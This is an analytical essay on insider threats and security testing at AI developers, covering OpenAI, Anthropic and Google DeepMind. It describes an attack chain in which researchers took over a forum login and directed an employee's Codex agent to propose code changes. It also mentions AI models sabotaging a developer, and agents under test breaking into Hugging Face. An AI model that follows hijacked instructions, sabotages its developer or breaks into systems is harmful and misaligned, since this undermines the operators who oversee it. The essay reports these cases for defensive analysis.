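The recording also probably went on for longer than two days. In a court filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports their claims that many of these may discuss trade secrets, that he had sorted the files by date and content, and that he seems to have uploaded some to a file-sharing service. If the prosecutors are right, he had been recording meetings for weeks before anybody found the device.

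Prosecutors describe several earlier warning signs. Alfozan had asked a workplace software tool which rooms the company's leaders and outside partners used. He had no authority to enter the conference room, yet cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near it almost a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). These actions look suspicious mainly because somebody later found a recorder. Asking about meeting rooms and walking past one are ordinary, so a monitor that flagged either would flag much of the staff.

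The conference room itself had no camera in September. OpenAI then installed one, which allegedly filmed Alfozan checking behind the television in early October. The company also found a similar recorder in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification, more evidence than a careful person would have left.

The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The company therefore had nine days to gather evidence while he was still an employee. Prosecutors said he, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, so waiting was risky, although his lawyer says he had booked the trip beforehand.

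The motive is in dispute. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while making the recordings. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government. Prosecutors told the court they were not aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At a later hearing, they said he had trade-secret material on his computer. A judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

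OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement and all the allegations could be true, because information can also leak through conversations. Limits on copying the weights would not have prevented someone from recording conversations with a device that cost about $24.

### What AI adds to monitoring

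An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had "used our models to understand the device and where it had come from", and that this had helped it identify the employee who planted it. By this account, security staff found the recorder first, and the models then helped with the investigation.

It is hard to tell how much the models helped. OpenAI has given few details, it sells the models it praised, and it had other evidence, including camera footage and a bag containing the suspect's wallet. The claim is still plausible, because an investigation like this involves searching door records, camera footage and computer logs for one person whose movements fit, and a model can read far more of these in a day than a human can. AI may also have helped the suspect. Prosecutors say somebody used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask for help building such a recorder, and the requests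 have become part of the evidence against him.

If AI cut the time needed to investigate each alarm from four hours to 24 minutes, the single investigator at the company of 3,000 could handle ten times as many. The company could then use a more sensitive monitor that wrongly flags 10% of staff each month, if that helped it catch less obvious thefts. But it would also be examining the activity of 300 innocent people a month, who might object to a machine reading their messages as much as to a person doing so.

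In Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Buck Shlegeris argues that capable AI could make insider security much easier, because it could review everything staff do on their computers, carry out risky tasks for them and limit each person to the permissions they need. Shlegeris grants that very detailed permissions annoy people and slow them down. The difficulty is partly cultural, because engineers have to give up access they are used to and managers have to support the rule when it delays a deadline. AI could do the tedious work of writing the rules, but somebody would still have to persuade staff to accept them.

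Shlegeris is very unsure how much these methods would reduce overall risk. He also sets aside the possibility that the monitoring AI might work against the company. A developer that relies on an AI monitor has to secure the monitor too, including against employees who can change its instructions.

### What surveillance does to loyal staff

A false alarm rate of 1% a month adds up over time. If the errors were random, 11% of loyal staff would come under suspicion at least once in a year, or roughly 340 people in a company of 3,000, and 45% would over five years.

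False alarms fall more often on some employees than on others. A monitor that watches for odd hours and large transfers will keep flagging people who work at night or move data for their jobs. One that watches for foreign travel will keep flagging people with parents abroad, who may reasonably conclude that the company distrusts them because of where they come from, even if nobody wrote such a rule. A company can reduce this imbalance by counting how often its alarms fall on each group and changing rules that catch no insiders.

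An organisation can become less secure if its staff stop trusting the security team. Someone who has just typed a password into a fake login page should report it within minutes, but may hesitate if the security team treats every odd event as a possible betrayal. People who feel watched may also move their conversations to private phones, which the company can't monitor. The size of these effects at AI developers is mostly guesswork. There is still a trade-off between watching staff closely and keeping their trust, because reports from colleagues and from people who have made a mistake are among the easiest warnings for a company to get.

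Protecting employees' privacy also matters for security. Like vetting files, a record of everybody's messages and movements would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit. The monitoring team also has the kind of wide access that Snowden and Hanssen abused, so somebody needs to monitor it too. The company can log every search investigators make and require two people to approve opening an individual's messages. It can also deny the team access to the weights, since investigators rarely need a copy of them.

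Companies have legal reasons to go further in looking for insiders than their staff would like. McConnell warns that failing to detect an insider may expose a company to official investigations, and notes that the Justice Department encourages companies to report such cases themselves. Companies face no comparable pressure to respect the privacy of 340 people they wrongly suspected, most of whom will never find out.

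### People who report danger

An employee who collects evidence that a model is dangerous behaves much like a thief. Both may read documents outside their own project, save copies and talk to outsiders, and monitoring can detect the copying but not the reason for it. If employees expect to be investigated whenever they look into a safety problem, some will stop looking, and the public may not hear about risks that the company would rather keep secret.

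Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024 shows how hard such cases can be to judge from outside. OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers. He said that the document contained nothing sensitive, and that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending board members a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that raising those concerns had led to his dismissal. A monitor that flagged the document could not have settled which side was right.

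California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone at the company who can act on it. It also requires these developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. The protection against punishment covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may have to rely on more general laws.

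People outside a company can also worry that it will obtain their private messages. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 53 at the advocacy group Encode AI, said in October 2025 that OpenAI had served him with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, seeking his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk* (2025). The subpoena came out of OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, and Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. Whatever OpenAI's purpose, an employee who hears about such a demand has less reason to assume that a conversation with an outside group will stay private.

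A company can protect whistleblowers and still monitor its staff. It can promise not to read messages to regulators, lawyers or the anonymous channel, and have somebody outside the security team check that it doesn't. An outside body can review the dismissal of anyone fired for leaking after raising a safety concern. A thief might exploit these exceptions, so they should cover documents and messages but never copies of a model.

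That limit hardly hinders whistleblowers. Someone who wants to report a danger may need a test result or an internal email, but almost never needs the weights. A developer can therefore closely monitor every attempt to copy its weights while reading little of what its staff write to each other. It can't protect ideas this way, because any monitor that could detect a researcher explaining a training method to a rival could also detect one explaining a danger to a journalist.

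## Checking what AI developers do now

A company could adopt most of the measures described so far without waiting for a government. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of these measures AI developers had adopted by the end of 2026. The companies publish what they intend to do but little about how well it works, so most of the evidence about their practice comes from break-ins, leaks and dissatisfied staff.

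### Which insiders Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic has made the most specific claims. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, listed the attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard should stop, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out. The list left out states that target Anthropic in particular, for example by recruiting an insider.

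A footnote then narrowed the promise about employees. Anthropic undertook to guard against "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and anyone whom a state has compromised. Earlier versions had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard therefore covers employees who would have to break into something before they could steal a model, but not those who already work with the weights. (An insider needs no particular skill to count as sophisticated.)

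The excluded employees still face controls, including Anthropic's two-person approval rule and its limits on outgoing data. The list of planned controls that Anthropic (2026) first published in October 2024 also includes clearance levels for staff, sweeps of its offices for listening devices, trials in which outside experts play an insider, and fake model weights left on the network as bait. The bait should produce few false alarms, because hardly anybody has an innocent reason to open a file that no project uses. Anthropic said in 2024 that many of the controls were already in place, but did not say which ones.

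Anthropic gave two reasons for the exclusion, one for each danger that ASL-3 addresses. The first danger is that a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thought this would require many people to have a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than through theft. The second danger comes from models that can do a junior researcher's work. Here Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

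Critics weren't convinced, because the standard is meant to stop organised cybercriminals, who often get in by taking over an employee's account. If that employee works with the weights, the criminals gain the same access as an insider whom the standard excludes. Critics also argued that a stolen model that can do research could speed up a less careful rival.

The timing also attracted suspicion, because Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections eight days after the change. Anthropic may have weakened the requirement because it could not meet the old one, but no public evidence shows whether this was the reason. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when a journalist asked about a different pledge, a spokesperson denied that the company could change its policy at any time and pointed to a process that includes board approval. Requiring board approval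 makes a hasty change less likely, but it isn't an outside check.

### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Anthropic runs its Claude models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that a corporate espionage team at one of these companies could get to the machines and extract the weights fairly easily if an executive backed it. Anthropic's policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it commits to protect against, so he concluded that the company was probably breaking its own policy.

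Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere, including in cloud data centres. He later added that the May 2025 change had dealt with Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, also said the policy did not cover this scenario. He counted people with authorised access at a partner company as insiders, and doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka thought there was about a 6% chance that, within a year, one of the three cloud companies would consider attempting theft worth the risk.

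The estimated risk depends on how many people the exclusion covers, and so on how "insider" is defined. Habryka had assumed 50 to 100 people, but thought Karnofsky's definition would include 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying the company in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal is 0.5% to 1% for the smaller group and 18% to 26% for the larger one, or about thirty times as high. The second estimate is too high if most of those people only had physical access to a locked machine.

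Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer text. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy, which it calls a voluntary framework. The company now sets out its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and its estimates of danger in Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for an outside review of those reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's public summaries of the four versions it issued between February and May 2026 do not mention human insiders, so they do not indicate that the company has extended its promise to the people it excluded in 2025.

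### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security controls for models with dangerous capabilities, including giving staff only the access they need, monitoring systems and arranging independent audits. OpenAI does not specify in the framework which insiders it expects to stop. Its commitments are too general for a critique like Habryka's to show that the company has broken them.

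Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on RAND's scale. In the September 2025 version, it recommends security at roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Under this framework, a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon might need no particular protection from a disgruntled employee, because RAND's scale covers insiders only from SL3 upwards. DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, since one company's security achieves much less if its rivals guard similar models badly.

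None of the three companies claims in these documents to stop an employee who has access to the weights and works for a capable state. DeepMind comes closest with SL4, but it only recommends that level, and only for models that can automate research.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

In November 2026 Reuters published an investigation of security at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said that some employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about lax security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some of those employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

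The five people's main example was the company's "monorepo", a single shared store that held most of its code. Anyone who could open it could see the details of sensitive projects they didn't work on. Its size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for sharing code, and on Slack, its internal chat system.

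Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but Reuters did not trace the break-in to an unreviewed tool.

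OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor all of its code. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and one of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The two accounts could both be true if the complaints are mostly about earlier years. The sources are unnamed, and people who lost an argument with management may remember mostly the worst problems, but OpenAI did not deny having the monorepo.

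A 2023 intrusion had already revealed a weakness in OpenAI's open culture, when an outsider got into the company's systems and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which means any employee could have read the same details. Leopold Aschenbrenner then shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members. The public did not learn of the intrusion until July 2024.

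### Two intrusions by security companies

In July 2026 three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's monorepo in less than 72 hours. C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude* describes how they did it:

1. OpenAI's public discussion forum used outdated software to process pictures. With the help of Anthropic's Claude, the researchers made an image file that let them run their own commands on the forum's server.
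2. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Each login created a digital token, which also opened that person's ChatGPT account and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
3. One employee had connected Codex to the company's private code. The researchers told the agent to propose a change to that code, and it did.

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after receiving Hacktron's report and paid the researchers $6,500, as Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* also reported. Hacktron said it had stopped without examining the source code. In a later review, OpenAI found that the researchers had read limited information about the code and its past changes.

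The researchers took tokens from people who had already logged in, without tricking any employee, so a hardware security key would not have helped. A login for a discussion forum also opened the tools an employee used for work, a flaw OpenAI could fix without making anyone more careful.

According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), the researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI. In budget and effort, they resemble the attackers RAND's SL2 should stop, although they did not try to reach the weights. They also had an AI model far better at hacking than any available when RAND wrote its scale in 2024. If low-budget attackers keep getting more capable, a company will need stronger controls to stay at the same level.

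In October 2026 another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, its human researchers failed for several days before its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in business software from other suppliers. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including, according to NDTV, channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. A foreign intelligence service could use the salaries and job offers to look for employees who might feel underpaid.

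Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not accessed source code or weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

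Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells AI security services to the US government and Anthropic was about to list its shares. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. According to Infobae, he thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

The two intrusions and the recorder in OpenAI's conference room are good evidence that outsiders can reach an AI developer's internal discussions, but they provide almost no evidence about how well it protects its weights. Infobae's article says developers guard their models closely while using the same tools as any ordinary company for payroll and internal chat, such as Slack, and it credits the models' protection with stopping all three incidents. But nobody involved is known to have attacked that protection. Hacktron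 stopped after its first proposed change, Cathedral says it limited itself, and a recorder can't copy a file.

### Model weights that have leaked

Two leaks of model weights are well known. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it.

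In both cases the developer had given the weights to people outside the company, so nobody had to get around an access list, a two-person rule or a cap on outgoing data to leak them. The leaks show that a developer loses control once it gives copies to outsiders who have little to lose by sharing them. They provide much less evidence about whether an employee could steal a model that never leaves a guarded server.

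No later leak of a leading developer's closed weights seems to have become public by November 2026. This is mildly encouraging, because a disgruntled employee or an activist would probably have published a stolen model. But it is almost no evidence against theft by states, which would keep the model to themselves.

### Former spies on the payroll

AI developers have been hiring people who used to work in intelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring. Anthropic hired 9 people for counter-intelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

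These figures count new hires, not people still in the job, and they don't cover what the new staff do. But even a few dozen is a lot for this work, since one full-time investigator in the earlier example could check every alarm at a company of 3,000. If the new staff do similar work, the companies are more likely to miss an insider because their monitors can't detect the theft than because nobody has time to check the alarms.

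*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has installed turnstiles and enclosed "tented spaces", and keeps meeting rooms for visitors apart from private ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its employees. It also told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that states might pressure employees after they join.

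OpenAI trains its staff to expect spies. Mint describes a training scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and gradually asks about work. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners are working for someone else. Wiping a whiteboard removes the information whatever the cleaner intends, but warnings about friendly strangers work only if employees remember them at the right moment, and the phishing trials give little reason to rely on that.

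Executives are particularly hard to secure because security staff work for them. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia after reports of an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets were compromised. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, said that security teams "don't have a veto" over what executives do, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, guessed that 90% of companies ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive.

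A developer can reduce the risk from its chief executive's friendships, which it can't control, by not allowing the chief executive to copy the model weights. Executives rarely need to handle the weights themselves, but they do need to know the company's plans and main research results, so this precaution protects models much better than it protects ideas.

### What the law requires and who checks

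California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by "internal or external parties". Each company decides which measures are adequate, and the law does not require an independent audit. The state's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own published framework.

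The law requires a developer to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model and no death or injury resulted, the developer would have no duty under this rule to tell California, even if it discovered the theft.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders. The code's measures include background checks on staff and contractors who could access unreleased model weights. Signatories also agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused.

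The code is voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. In August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the act's rules for such models. Public conclusions from the office about any developer's insider security are hard to find. The code also calls for outside security reviews, but the public normally cannot read them.

Investors may be a more persistent audience. American rules require listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to shareholders. Anthropic came under this rule when it listed its shares in November 2026. But the company itself judges whether an incident matters enough, and it can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed.

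### Whether speed always wins

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He thought competition made speed more important to them than security, even security against America's greatest adversaries. Infobae's article similarly argues that securing sales software takes time away from building the next model, which companies in a race will always prioritize.

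OpenAI says it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. According to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. In 2025, Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. In a company of 3,000, that would be 150 to 300 people.

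If the account of the reassigned engineers is right, DePue's claim is too strong, because a company in the middle of the race can move a large group of engineers to security. But OpenAI moved them after Hacktron had reached its code and after its own agents had attacked another company, although employees had been giving warnings for years. OpenAI also calls its next effort an "internal security sprint", which suggests that the effort will be temporary. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that competition makes companies act late and mainly on weaknesses that somebody has just exposed.

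OpenAI paid $6,500 to someone who reported a way to access its source code, when investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion. A bounty that small gives skilled people little reason to look for such a route, and someone who found one could probably sell it for far more.

The pressure will probably not ease soon. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring quickly, and staff often move between rivals, taking what they know with them. Both companies have also tried to keep an open research culture because it attracts good people and helps them come up with ideas.

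### AI agents with an employee's access

AI agents could reduce the number of people who need sensitive access. If an agent can run an experiment on the weights and return only the result, the researcher doesn't need access to the weights. But the agent then has that access instead. Martin and Mercer point out that organisations use AI because it can process far more information than people, so they tend to give it wide access. An agent may also collect permissions over time, as employees do when they change roles and nobody cancels their old ones.

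In the Hacktron intrusion, the employee's coding agent had lasting access to the code and followed instructions from somebody who had taken over the account. The agent did not malfunction or turn against the company. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, stresses the difference between what such an agent can read and what it can change. The researchers had only proposed a change, and a company can still require another person to approve one before it takes effect, but no such step protects code that the agent can read.

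The usual formula for betrayal also does not work for AI agents, because a thousand copies of one model, unlike a thousand employees, may all follow the same malicious instruction. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different suppliers check one another, which would help as long as the models do not share a weakness.

### What has failed and what nobody has tried

Break-ins and leaks at AI developers are evidence against only the security measures those companies had adopted, though people often cite these incidents as evidence that insider security can't work.

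| Practice | Public record at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sensitive discussions on widely shared internal channels | Failed at OpenAI in 2023; Cathedral reached such discussions at Anthropic in 2026 |
| One login that opens many work tools | Failed at OpenAI in July 2026 |
| Giving weights to outside researchers or customers | Failed with LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024 |
| Two people to approve access to weights | In use at Anthropic; no published test against an insider |
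| Caps on outgoing data | Partly in place at Anthropic in 2025; no published test |
| Fake weights as bait | Planned by Anthropic in 2024; no published results |
| Closed buildings and separate meeting areas | In use at Meta and OpenAI; no published results |
| Government-standard vetting of everyone near the weights | No developer is known to have tried it |
| A sealed network that meets SL5 | No developer claims to have one |

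The first three practices gave many people more access than they needed, or gave too much access to anyone with one stolen login. Their failure is a reason to restrict access, but it is weak evidence about what happens once a company has done so. A pessimist can fairly reply that the companies left these weaknesses in place despite years of warnings, so it is doubtful that they will adopt the more expensive measures in time.

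The remaining practices have no public record of success or failure. Anthropic's two-person rule, for example, may have stopped several thieves, or none may have tried. A company could test such a practice by paying someone to attempt a theft.

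## Testing whether insider security works

The lack of any publicly known theft of a leading developer's closed weights is only weak evidence that a developer is secure. Deliberate tests could provide much stronger evidence either way.

### What a year without news is worth

Suppose that an insecure developer has a 50% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, a secure one has a 5% chance, and one theft in five becomes public. The chance of a year with no publicly known theft is then 90% for the insecure developer and 99% for the secure one. After one such year, someone who had thought a developer equally likely to be either should raise their confidence that it is secure from 50% to about 52%. Ten such years would raise it to 72%, if the developer's security stayed the same.

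News of a theft is much stronger evidence, because it is ten times as likely at the insecure developer. It would lower the same person's confidence from 50% to 9%.

Both results assume that the same share of thefts becomes public at each developer, which is doubtful because a secure developer should notice more of them. If the secure developer notices and discloses half of its thefts, and the insecure one only one in twenty, the public hears of a theft in 2.5% of years at either developer. Neither a reported theft nor the lack of one then helps the public tell which developer is secure. So a company that says it knows of no theft should also show how well it can detect one.

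### Employees who play the thief

A company can find out more by asking a trusted employee to steal from it. Such an exercise might run like this:

1. A few senior people authorise the attempt in writing and agree when it must stop. They don't tell the security team.
2. An engineer who works with the model tries to get a copy out, using only the access and knowledge that come with the job.
3. The target is a dummy file with the same size and protection as the real weights, so a successful theft does no harm.
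4. The organisers record when the engineer starts, what the engineer tries and when anybody notices.
5. The company repairs the weaknesses, and a different engineer tries again.

An employee knows which rules colleagues ignore and which old server nobody checks. Professional attackers know more about breaking into systems, and an insider working for a state could have both kinds of knowledge. To imitate such an insider, Gekker and colleagues want testers to have insider logins, access to the buildings, full knowledge of the systems and a stand-in for undiscovered software flaws. They also want testers to be allowed to use malicious software, deceive staff and simulate the work of spies. They warn that companies often spend too little on such exercises or forbid the most realistic methods. Like Ladish, they think only governments can fully imitate the most capable states, so they want governments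 to run some of the tests using what they know from intelligence.

Suppose an engineer would succeed in 60% of attempts at an insecure developer and 5% at a secure one. A single failed attempt would then be about as informative as nine years without news. If someone were initially 50% confident that the developer is secure, three failures in a row would raise their confidence to 93%, while a single success would lower it to 8%.

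These exercises measure what a traitor could do, but not how likely anybody is to become one. The engineer isn't risking prison, so may be bolder than a real thief. But a real thief can wait years for a good opportunity, while an exercise might last a few weeks.

### Decoy files

The fake model weights that Anthropic planned to use as bait are another kind of test. If an intruder finds five model files that look alike, four of them fake, and copies one at random, the chance of setting off an alarm is 80%. An engineer who uses the model every day knows which file is real, so decoys work better against someone with a stolen login or a curious colleague than against the insiders that Anthropic's standard excludes.

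A year without a decoy alarm is somewhat better evidence of security than a year without news of a theft. If half of all thieves would touch a decoy, the chance of a year without an alarm is 75% at the insecure developer and 97.5% at the secure one. Ten such years would raise a person's confidence that a developer is secure from 50% to 93%, compared with 72% after ten years without news. This assumes that the alarm works, so testers should occasionally open a decoy without warning the people who are supposed to respond.

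Decoys can also help trace leaked documents. A company can give each team a copy with a slightly different harmless detail, and if one of those details appears outside the company, it knows which copy leaked. This fails if a researcher explains the idea in their own words, and a false detail in a technical document could mislead the people who need it.

### Numbers an auditor could check

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers regularly give regulators evidence about insiders' means, motive and opportunity. Means include any dangerous help an insider could get from an unreleased model. Evidence about motive would include a summary of vetting, the number of people the company has flagged as a concern, and any breaches of security rules, whether malicious or not.

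The number of people a monitor flags is hard to interpret. The guide treats a low number as reassuring if vetting is thorough, but a monitor that detects nothing also produces a low number. In the earlier example of 3,000 employees, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 30 innocent people a month. If a company using that monitor reported only two, the monitor would most likely not be working properly. A regulator therefore also needs to know how many planted thefts the monitor catches.

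Evidence about opportunity is easier to check. The guide recommends reporting roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including access to retired but still capable models and to versions without safety filters. An auditor can compare the official list with everyone the computer system would allow to copy the weights. If the list has 50 names but the system would allow 400 people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying the company in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal that year is 33%, compared with 5% for the 50 people listed.

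Counts of refused approvals need a similar check. If approvers have accepted all 5,000 requests they received, every request may have been legitimate, or the approvers may not have read them. The company can find out by planting bad requests. If approvers accept 5 of 50, the best estimate is that a traitor has a 10% chance of getting approval, though the true figure could plausibly be as high as 20%. For the 50 people on the official list, the yearly chance of a theft would then be about 0.5% to 1%. That estimate doesn't hold if managers often override the approval system, so the company should report every override too.

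How quickly a company detects misuse matters mainly relative to how long a theft takes. If a cap on outgoing data stretches the theft over two months, a company that usually notices within ten days will stop most thefts, but ten days is too slow if the thief can copy everything in an afternoon. Exercises measure detection time better than real cases do, because the organisers know when each theft began and can count the thieves who weren't caught.

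Companies may also learn to improve the numbers without improving security. For example, a company judged by how often it refuses requests could refuse more harmless ones. Gekker and colleagues want independent auditors to test the controls as well as read the documents. They suggest rotating auditors and barring them from advising the companies they audit, as American law has required of accountants since the Enron scandal. Some of the paper's authors work for a security firm that sells such audits.

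It isn't yet clear that such audits work. Gekker and colleagues call for research on whether audits find real weaknesses, whether different auditors reach the same verdict, and whether companies that do well in audits suffer fewer incidents. The last question could take decades to answer, because there are few leading developers and known thefts are rare. Researchers could answer the first two much sooner by planting weaknesses and having several teams of auditors look for them.

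### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, has staged mock commando attacks on them since 1991. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required these "force-on-force" tests at each nuclear power plant every three years.

The NRC's inspectors spend a week studying the plant's defences. With help from US special forces, they design attacks on its weak points. A few weeks later, a mock attacking force tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and a separate group of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

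According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors ran 33 exercises in 2025. The defence was effective in 30 and ineffective in two, and in the other the guards saved only some of the targeted equipment. In 2023 the NRC recorded one ineffective defence in 35 exercises, and one exercise without a clear result. Since 2018 the defence has been ineffective in zero to two exercises a year. The two failures in 2025 are a rate of 6%, but with so few exercises the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 20%.

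In a 2026 staff paper, the NRC said that the exercises still exposed weaknesses that inspectors could not readily see in a plant's security plans, even after several earlier rounds of testing. In a CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen 2026), an NRC employee said that ordinary inspections had also found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. This is a good reason not to judge AI developers' security only by the plans they publish.

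The high pass rate is less reassuring than it looks because the guards know that a mock attack is coming. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* contrasts one failure in 23 nuclear exercises in 2014 with reports that American airport screeners failed 95% of tests in which undercover testers carried mock explosives or banned weapons. The two jobs are very different, but surprise probably explains some of the gap. The NRC also rated every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 as a finding of very low security significance, which seems lenient given that the mock attackers had won.

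Force-on-force exercises are also a limited model for testing insiders. In its public accounts of them, the NRC describes armed attacks and doesn't mention a disloyal employee, although it requires plants to prepare for attackers with inside help. Other NRC inspections are more relevant to AI developers. In 2025 the agency completed 12 inspections of how plants decide whom to trust with access, which led to two findings. It also completed 26 cybersecurity inspections, which led to 41 findings. Cybersecurity accounted for two thirds of all security findings at power plants that year.

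The NRC publishes the number of failures but keeps the details secret. AI developers could do the same, which would answer the objection that publishing test results helps thieves.

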